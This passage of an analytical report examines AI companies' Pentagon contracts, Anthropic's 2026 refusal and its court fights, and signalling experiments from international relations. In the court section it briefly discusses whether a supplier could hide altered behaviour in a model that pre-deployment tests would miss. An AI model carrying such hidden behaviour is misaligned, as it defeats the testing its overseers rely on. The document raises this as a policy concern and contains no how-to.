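All four companies signed prototype "other transaction" agreements with the Pentagon. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this type of agreement as a flexible but legally binding way to pay for new technology without all the rules that govern an ordinary defence contract. Such agreements usually include a description of the task and a schedule of milestones, each with a payment, as in the US government template *Agreement No. HR0011-XX-9-XXXX*. That template comes from another part of the Pentagon, so the AI agreements may differ from it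 in detail.

According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company agreed first to identify with the Pentagon where AI could be useful, and eventually to design a prototype service for it. The initial $2 million presumably paid for the early part of that work.

The companies may earn more from later production contracts than from the prototypes. If the Pentagon chose a company competitively and its prototype succeeds, US law allows the Pentagon to award that company a production contract without a new competition. The 16 June notice that lists OpenAI's agreement also lists a contract awarded under this exception. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, received up to $96 million for wireless networks, with no rival bidder. HigherGov lists OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's agreements as competed, so these companies could also receive production contracts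 this way if their prototypes succeed.

The Pentagon can stop buying at little cost, because nothing obliges it to spend up to the contract ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* shows that by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. This doesn't prove the military made little use of OpenAI's models, since it could also get them through other suppliers. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), Microsoft's version of OpenAI's technology had won approval for the highest classification level months before OpenAI had a contract of its own.

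It is harder for a company to take back a model it has already supplied. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered Anthropic's position in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Everyone agreed that the Pentagon was free to drop Claude and find another supplier. But Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, testified that once Claude runs on a closed classified system, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the Pentagon did not dispute this. A company that regretted its decision could presumably withhold its next model but not retrieve the one it had supplied. A quarrel between a supplier and the Pentagon therefore gives a rival no reason to assume that the American military has lost the capability.

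### What the companies forbade

Anthropic's restrictions are the best documented of the four. Its ordinary usage policy bans, among other things, designing weapons and watching people without their consent. An addendum for government customers relaxes some of these rules, for example by allowing Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had Claude Gov models, which are less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threats. Anthropic kept two prohibitions throughout, on lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and on mass surveillance of Americans.

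A Chinese official would notice that the ban on mass surveillance covers Americans, while the addendum permits work on foreign intelligence, for which China is an obvious subject. In its complaint, Anthropic also lists software for both offensive and defensive cyber operations among the defence uses it considers compatible with its principles. Only the limit on autonomous weapons would do much to protect a Chinese soldier. The restrictions are evidence that Anthropic was willing to refuse its government something, but they offer a rival state little security.

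OpenAI's restrictions are harder to assess. In its account of the June award, OpenAI (2025) wrote that every use must be consistent with its "usage policies and guidelines", which no longer ruled out military work. Kelly (2025), announcing Google's award in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, and xAI (2025), announcing its own, mention no restrictions, although the companies may have negotiated some in private or applied their general terms of use.

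### The money at stake

The agreements were small compared with the companies' sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $10 billion by June 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI wins $200M US Defence Pentagon deal* (2025). At that rate, the company took in the contract's full $200 million ceiling in about a week, and the $2 million the Pentagon had committed in less than two hours. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at more than $5 billion in August 2025, so its ceiling was worth about two weeks of sales. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in roughly $400 billion in 2025, or $200 million in under five hours. The ceiling probably mattered most to xAI, the youngest of the four.

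These comparisons understate what the companies hoped to gain. Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic expected its public-sector business to bring in several hundred million dollars a year in 2026 and billions within five years, according to the court's order. That business grew fourfold between December 2025 and the end of January 2026.

The companies were also willing to give up short-term revenue to get into government, and offered their products for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Within a week it had a deal to supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and in September it announced that xAI would charge 42 cents per organisation for its Grok models.

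### What signing cost

OpenAI and Google had to withdraw published promises before taking military contracts. OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. In February 2025, five months before its Pentagon award, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic instead wrote exceptions for government customers into its policy.

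Rewriting a policy costs almost no money, and nobody has a good way to measure how much trust a company loses by it. Foreign readers could learn at least as much from the policy changes as from the contracts. An observer who saw OpenAI lift its ban on military use in January 2024 already knew that the company was open to military work, so the June 2025 contract should have changed that observer's view less than the view of someone who had missed the policy change.

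Staff can also pressure a company to give up a contract. The usual comparison is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) recounts that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to withdraw from it, though it dates the letter to 2019 instead of 2018. Google then decided not to renew the contract. After OpenAI's deal with Anduril, Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* (2024) reported dissent among "some employees" but gave no number. The deal still went ahead, and six months later OpenAI signed directly with the Pentagon.

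Companies seldom publish how many customers leave over a political decision. OpenAI's revenue was still growing quickly six months after the Anduril announcement, so any users who left in protest were too few to stop that growth. Some may well have left, but total revenue doesn't show how many.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had little to lose in China, where a rival government could most easily have punished them. They did not offer their chatbots in mainland China before they took on military work, so Beijing could not retaliate by shutting the chatbots out. Beijing has sanctioned Anduril, but Anduril was already an arms maker.

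The largest burden on record was qualifying for the work. Anthropic told the court that in 2023 it began building the infrastructure and partnerships for government work. It went through an 18-month vetting process for permission to support classified projects, and in June 2025 it obtained approval to handle sensitive unclassified data at impact levels 4 and 5. Any would-be supplier has to make this kind of investment in future sales, so it is weak evidence of the company's principles.

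It does show that Anthropic was preparing for government work in the year it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included the promise to pause. The promise and the preparations were part of one strategy from early on. Readers who take the contracts as proof that Anthropic later abandoned its original outlook have the order of events wrong, though they may still think the outlook was a poor one.

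### Why they said they signed

The companies' reasons for working with the military differ more than their contracts do. Altman said in the Anduril and OpenAI release that the partnership would help protect American military personnel and help national security officials "understand and responsibly use" the technology. He also supported "U.S.-led efforts" to make AI uphold democratic values. Anthropic argued that democracies need to keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse, and offered to help the Pentagon anticipate how adversaries would use AI. xAI said that supporting the government was part of its mission and that it was glad to give back to the country. Jim Kelly, a Google vice-president, wrote mostly about efficiency, computing capacity and secure cloud services.

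A company that sincerely wanted international limits on AI could still sign a military contract to protect soldiers. People who favour arms control do not usually want their own army left defenceless in the meantime, and shooting down an uncrewed drone kills nobody. A rival may still dislike the result, because troops who are safe from drones can operate in places where they could not before.

A sincere company might also take a military contract to shape how the military uses AI, but this works only if the military accepts the company's rules. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's for a while. The court found no sign that it had objected to the company's policy before the dispute, and in that period it granted Anthropic a security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. An observer in the summer of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had gained some influence. The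 collapse of the contract in 2026 showed that this influence was weaker than it had looked.

The argument about democracies is the hardest to reconcile with cooperation. A company might sincerely think that a lead gives the United States time to make AI safe and a stronger position in negotiating limits for everyone. To Beijing, however, the plan looks like an offer to negotiate after China has lost the race, and a state that expects such an offer has good reason to develop AI faster.

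A sincere company could have signed, and all but the most demanding observers should accept that. But an insincere company could have signed too, giving up no more and issuing the same press release, so the separation condition fails. The companies' published reasons for signing are useful mainly for showing whom each regarded as the opponent. OpenAI and Anduril named China, Anthropic spoke of authoritarian misuse, and the Google and xAI announcements mentioned no adversary.

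### The view from abroad

Rival states could learn all of this without espionage. The China Daily group's Asian website carried Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) the day after the award, including the Pentagon's sentence about warfighting. From there, a patient analyst could find the contract ceilings, obligations and serial numbers and, after March 2026, several pages of sworn testimony about what Anthropic allowed.

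He could also learn where American officials might use these models. The July release from CDAO described access for the combatant commands and the Joint Staff, and generative AI inside existing military platforms. One of these was the Maven Smart System, a descendant of the programme Google's employees protested against in 2018, though the release did not specify whose models the system used. Anthropic's announcement added that the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would make the company's AI available to more than 10,000 staff, in support of research that included nuclear deterrence. Readers in Beijing may have paid more attention to that sentence than to the $200 million.

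As DefenseScoop pointed out, the June notice did not describe the missions OpenAI's prototypes would serve. Outsiders also could not tell how thoroughly anyone had tested the models for those missions. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, acknowledged in the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* that some research projects can go without a formal risk assessment, but she thought these awards needed one because they concerned critical national security work.

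Security approvals are a poor guide to which models the military uses. Google's cloud had approval for secret and top secret data by July 2025, and xAI promised classified versions of its models "soon". Yet Anthropic's March 2026 complaint, relying on press reports, described Claude as the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. An analyst who inferred use from the approvals would probably have overestimated how many models were on those systems.

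The Pentagon and OpenAI describe the purpose of the same contract differently. The Pentagon's notice refers to "warfighting", while OpenAI's announcement lists examples such as better health care for service members and their families, simpler handling of purchasing data, and cyber defence. Both descriptions can be true if the agreement is broad enough to cover all of these uses. A foreign military planner who has to choose between them will probably believe the Pentagon, because it is the customer.

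## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions on military use of Claude or lose the US government as a customer. Anthropic kept two of them. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence work on security grounds. Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of its principles than any contract it had signed, because the Pentagon had warned the company that it would lose the government as a customer.

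### From a new project to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, and from 4 December Dario Amodei exchanged draft contract language on the rest with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its contracts for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general rule.

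In February, news outlets reported that the US military had used Claude in its January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. There is little evidence that Anthropic objected or that the dispute began with such an objection. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation while talking to a software supplier. He did not name the operation, and the government's records do not show whether the executive was worried about the mission's legality or the model's ability to do the job. Before the government took any action, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

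Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential.

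On the day of that meeting, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. The timing doesn't prove that the Pentagon was involved. But anyone following Anthropic from abroad that week saw it abandon one well-known commitment and then take a large risk to keep two others.

### What Anthropic refused

Amodei (2026) announced the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The first use he ruled out was mass domestic surveillance, though he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. Because such purchases are legal, a promise to stay within the law would not have met his concern.

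The second was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei objected that current AI is too unreliable for this. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy.

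Anthropic was willing to continue with everything else the military used Claude for, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

The surveillance limit did not protect foreigners. The weapons limit would lapse once the technology was good enough, and Anthropic had offered to help get it there. A Chinese planner would find no promise in the statement that the company would keep AI out of American weapons in the 2030s.

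But he would find a second sacrifice in it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had argued for strong controls on chip exports. The lost revenue is at least as relevant to Beijing as the refusal. If losing money makes a company's position credible, this loss is evidence that Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

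### The order and the designations

Trump announced his order on social media on the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline passed. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out its products. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access to Claude the same day.

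Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March was much narrower than his post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. He also promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition, so that it would not lose important tools in the middle of major combat operations.

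Negotiations had not quite ended by 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter. Michael emailed Amodei that day about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memo describing the company as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### OpenAI's agreement

By the evening of Trump's order, the Pentagon had another supplier for its classified systems, OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, gives the terms of the deal, which was made the day before. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI nevertheless claimed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

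The contract's wording is weaker than that list. It forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the restriction by rewriting its own policy.

OpenAI relied more on technical safeguards. It supplies its models only through the cloud, which it argues rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. It also runs its own safety software and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users. This approach has some merit, because Anthropic's limits existed only on paper, and the company could neither see what the military asked Claude nor block a forbidden request.

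The government may have since weakened this protection. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. If the memo covers the safety software around a model, OpenAI would need permission to tighten its safeguards.

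On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. Amodei had described the gap in the law on such purchased data four days earlier. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement.

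Of these terms, only the exclusion of the NSA does much to protect foreigners, since spying on them is the agency's main work, and a new agreement could end that exclusion. The NSA began deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That news would have made it hard for a reader in Beijing to see one of the two companies as resisting the American security state and the other as serving it.

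OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every laboratory and had opposed the designation of Anthropic. The Pentagon was plainly willing to accept some written limits, at least when the contract also included an "all lawful purposes" clause and the company was not in a dispute with it.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under the first go to an ordinary federal court, but Congress requires challenges under the second to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

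| Government action | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | The California court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The California court struck it down |
| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | The California court struck it down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

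The Pentagon's main argument was about trust. In his memo, Michael warned that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. By his account, Anthropic had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer would understandably not want to seek a company's permission during a battle.

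Rita Lin, the judge in California, provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic had worked under the same limits for two years while the government praised its products and granted it a security clearance. The Pentagon first raised a supply-chain risk after the disagreement became public and imposed its penalties the day after Amodei's statement.

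Lin also rejected the security argument. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government eventually conceded that access to installed models was not its real concern and argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version before delivery. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and that Michael did not explain in his memo why those tests would miss such a change.

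The worry about a tampered model is reasonable, because tests can miss hidden behaviour, but it applies to every supplier. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company, which Lin thought rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism.

The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military AI supplies during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting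 of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found no retaliation and thought the Pentagon's decision was reasonable after Anthropic's refusal. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As Constantin summarises her opinion, the 2018 law is aimed at suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it, and its history concerns hostile states. A contractor that openly enforces its own terms does not fit that description. The majority's concern about reliability matters whatever the supplier's motives, but it is a better reason to buy from another supplier than to apply this label.

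On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that they believe the decision threatens all defence contractors, because no other court can revisit it. They also complained that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have mass domestic surveillance, and had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to keep its military AI within international law.

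The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic there would lift the remaining designation but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

There is also a case for the Pentagon's position that does not depend on the supply-chain label. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, published on Schneier on Security, security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call the government's threats vindictive. But they think the military can reasonably insist on products that meet its needs, since weapons such as hand grenades do not come with ethical guardrails. If the public finds autonomous weapons or mass surveillance unacceptable, they argue, Congress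 should restrict them, because one company's refusal offers little protection. Amodei answers that the law has not caught up with AI, and that until it does, a company should not supply a product for a task it believes the product cannot do safely.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the California court that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the Pentagon, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Before the dispute it had expected only several hundred million dollars from the public sector that year, so most of the loss would have come from private companies that also work for the military. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic was therefore a far bigger threat than the loss of a contract worth at most $200 million.

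Lin's provisional ruling in March stopped the ban before it could do all that damage. By then, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic about the risks of staying. Reuters reported that Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not been terminated. Lin attributed this to her order, which had kept the measures from taking effect.

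In the same week of March, Anthropic sued for relief, which gave it a reason to make its losses look large, and reassured its customers, which gave it a reason to make those losses look small. But an observer judging its character needs to know what it expected on 26 February. By then Hegseth had threatened to cut it off from everyone who worked with the Pentagon, so Anthropic took a serious financial risk unless it thought he was bluffing or was confident that a judge would intervene.

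Anthropic may also have expected its refusal to help its business. Schneier and Sanders argue that because the best models perform about equally well, a reputation for trustworthiness is worth money, "quite possibly" enough to make up for the lost contracts. They call the refusal "primarily posturing". If they are right, a company with weaker principles might have refused too.

### What signing cost OpenAI

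The harm to OpenAI is harder to measure. Its announcement gives no figures for users or staff lost over the agreement, and Schneier and Sanders, writing a week later, could only predict that the deal might prove a trap by politicising its products. The clearest evidence of dissent is a court brief supporting Anthropic, which OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity within two weeks of the deal. They disagreed with the Pentagon publicly and by name, but the brief does not show how many colleagues agreed with them or left.

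### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The military soon found other AI suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Michael in September as saying that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Users of the Maven targeting and intelligence software had switched months earlier. Michael said they preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had good reason to present the change as a success.

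He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can move work to a competitor more quickly, so the next company to refuse a use of its model will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

### What a rival could conclude

The earlier illustrative model, in which a steadfast company refuses with probability 0.30 and a pliable one with probability 0.05, gives a rough idea of how these events might affect a rival's beliefs. Treating Anthropic's rejection of the new terms as such a refusal, an observer who began with a belief of 0.40 that the company was steadfast would now have

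(0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80

The observer's estimate of American restraint also depends on b, the chance that a steadfast company could bind the government, and r, the chance that the government would restrain itself anyway. Suppose the government's response leads him to lower b from 0.10 to 0.02.

| | Belief that the company is steadfast | b | r | Chance of restraint |
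|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.232 |
| After it, with the company's influence unchanged | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.264 |
| After it, with less influence | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.213 |
| The same, with less faith in the government | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.164 |

The observer now considers Anthropic twice as likely to be steadfast as before, but expects slightly less restraint from the United States. Even if the observer were certain that the company was steadfast, the third figure would rise only to 0.216.

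Because the observer's belief in the company has doubled, he ends up less reassured only if he cuts b by more than half, to below 0.05. There are good reasons for a large cut. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's power to exclude the company, and the June memo limits what other suppliers can do to their models. Other facts support a smaller cut. OpenAI obtained some restrictions in writing, Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and the full D.C. Circuit may yet rule for the company. Overall, cutting b by more than half seems reasonable, though a cut to 0.02 seems somewhat severe.

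If Schneier and Sanders are right about the commercial value of refusing, the gain in trust is also smaller. If a pliable company's chance of refusing were 0.15 rather than 0.05, the observer's belief would be about 0.57 instead of 0.80.

He might also change his estimate of r. Hegseth's insistence on every lawful use suggests that the Pentagon wants to keep its options open, which is a reason to lower r. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, but that assurance was again about Americans. Lin's ruling is evidence that American courts can restrain the executive, but she was protecting a company's right to criticise the government and placed no limit on the weapons the Pentagon may build or the foreigners it may watch.

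## Experiments and archives on how words and acts are weighed

The estimates of how far Anthropic's refusal should change a rival's beliefs assume that the rival follows Bayes's rule. In experiments, people depart from that rule. When they know little about a speaker, they give more weight than theory allows to statements that would be just as easy to make if they were false. When they already distrust someone, they give too little weight to that person's reassuring acts. Archival records also show that leaders and intelligence services often look at different evidence about the same rival.

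### Words from a stranger

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), Tingley and Walter had students play a game in which a defender meets eight challengers one after another. Each challenger decides whether to enter the defender's territory, and the defender then fights or gives way. One defender in three is strong and prefers to fight. The others are weak and earn 160 points by giving way but 70 by fighting. Challengers know these odds and can see how the defender treated earlier challengers, but they do not know whether the defender is strong or weak.

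After five repetitions of the game, the experimenters let the defender send each challenger a private message saying whether it would fight. A defender that broke its word faced no penalty.

In the first round, 83 per cent of challengers entered when there were no messages, but only 38 per cent did after a threat. In theory the messages should have had no effect, because every defender has a reason to threaten. Defenders threatened in 91 per cent of cases, so even if all the strong ones did, a threat should have raised a challenger's belief that the defender was strong from 33 per cent to at most 37 per cent.

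Challengers had some reason to believe the threats, because defenders also became more likely to fight once they had said they would. On average, the same weak defenders fought about 16 percentage points more often in the first round when they could send a threat, though with only 16 defenders the result is borderline. Some may have disliked breaking their word. Tingley and Walter also suggest that a threat showed the defender understood the game.

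Threats no longer deterred challengers once they had seen how the defender behaved, and by the later rounds challengers were slightly more likely to enter after a threat than without one. If a defender had already backed down, 95 per cent entered when there were no messages and 85 per cent after a threat, but the sample was so small that the difference could easily be chance. All the students played without messages first, so practice may explain some of the change. Over the five repetitions without messages, challengers' behaviour changed little, but defenders' behaviour changed significantly between the first and the second, so Tingley and Walter left out the first repetition of each version when they compared defenders.

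When OpenAI proposed an international inspectorate in 2023, foreign governments had little evidence of how the company would behave. By the time Altman repeated the proposal in February 2026, they could look at OpenAI's policy changes and contracts. If the laboratory result carries over, the later statement should have counted for less, even if Altman was just as sincere. But the students were reacting to threats. A challenger who wrongly believes a threat misses a chance to gain points, whereas a state that wrongly believes a reassurance may leave itself open to attack, so states have more reason to be sceptical than the students did.

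### How much a signal has to cost

A signal with a small cost may be no more convincing than one with no cost. Quek tested this in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, who read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant was told that the threat involved one of his four types of cost, and that the cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each group had roughly 140 people.

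| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, the low-cost threat was no more credible than the free one. Its average score was slightly lower in all three cases, though the differences could be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might show that the sender was unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. The high-cost threat was clearly more credible than the free one for sunk and tied-hands costs. For instalment costs, the gain was too small to rule out chance, perhaps because people discount costs the sender has yet to bear.

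Reducible costs, which the sender recovers by doing what it said, worked at both levels. An AI company could try something similar by buying verification equipment now that would be useful only under an international agreement. It would get value from the equipment if the agreement came about, but would have wasted its money if it never meant to accept one.

The rows of the table are harder to compare with one another because the wording of the threat differs between them. Averages in the "no cost" column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone changed the score by more than a high sunk cost did.

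Politicians seem to respond to costly signals much as the public does. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon report a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the legislators thought a state was, as they did for the public. But the legislators differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained this better than their military or political experience. This is some of the best evidence that results from ordinary people apply to officials, though it again concerns a state's willingness to fight.

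Receivers can also ignore an informative signal. In an earlier game by Quek, more resolved players were more likely to pay for a costly signal, so a payment was good evidence of resolve. But their opponents gave way equally often whether or not they had seen a payment. Similarly, Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 could have made no difference to a foreign government even if it was strong evidence about the company.

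### Reassurance in the laboratory

States have opposite reasons to lie when they threaten and when they reassure. Yoder explains that a state bargaining over territory wants to seem more determined than it is, while a state offering reassurance wants to seem easier to live with. A state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise protect itself at the state's expense. The United States is in that position with AI, since China could respond to American military systems by building more of its own.

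*Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, by Yoder and Kyle Haynes, reports the experiments that bear most closely on the problem of reassurance. Their 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, produced 8,046 observations. The computer paired players at random and assigned each a type, benign or hostile. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. In each of two rounds they chose whether to cooperate or defect. The second round always paid the following amounts.

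| Player's type and choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, cooperates | $1.00 | $0 |
| Benign, defects | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Hostile, cooperates | $0.67 | $0 |
| Hostile, defects | $1.00 | $0.33 |

A hostile player always earns more in this round by defecting. A benign player does best if both cooperate but earns nothing if she cooperates and her partner defects. If p is the chance that her partner cooperates, she expects p dollars from cooperating and about (1 + p)/3 dollars from defecting, so she should cooperate when p is above one half.

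The first round paid between 0.2 and 2 times these amounts. Kydd's theory predicts that reassurance works best when the first round matters a moderate amount. If it matters very little, hostile players cooperate too, to exploit their partners later. If it matters a great deal, benign players are afraid to risk cooperating.

The students broadly behaved this way. When the first round was worth least, benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals. When it was worth most, they sent nearly 85 per cent. About half of all players were benign, so benign players were a little under 1.5 times as likely as the others to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and a little under 6 times as likely at the highest. The students' trust in a partner also rose more after the partner had cooperated at higher stakes.

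But far fewer benign pairs cooperated than the theory predicted. It predicted that all of them would cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. With all levels of trust taken together, the share that cooperated peaked at just over 40 per cent, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. Even when initial trust was high, the share never rose above 54 per cent.

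When trust started low, with a one-in-three chance that the partner was benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Kydd had argued that two well-meaning states could always find a suitable first step, however little they trusted each other at the start. The experiments suggest that people will often fail to take such a step even if one exists.

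Excessive pessimism accounts for part of this. When a benign player could expect to earn more by cooperating in the first round, she still defected 43 per cent of the time. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times the second, for example, cooperating had an expected payoff of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for defecting. Players who defected also learned less from what they saw. When a partner cooperated, the defectors' trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 for players who had cooperated. Defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, and cooperators 79 per cent.

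Yoder and Haynes expect policymakers, if anything, to be more rational than students, which would bring their behaviour closer to the theory. The students also had only a dollar at stake and were playing against strangers, whereas governments have more at stake and a history with their rivals. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

The result can still help the United States and China choose a first step. Agreeing on a common format for reporting tests would probably teach each side little about the other, because a hostile government would accept it too. Opening military AI programmes to inspection would tell them far more, but neither side is likely to begin there. A first step would have to be harder to accept than a common format but easier than inspection, and governments that start with low trust would have to take it.

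### The same act, two conclusions

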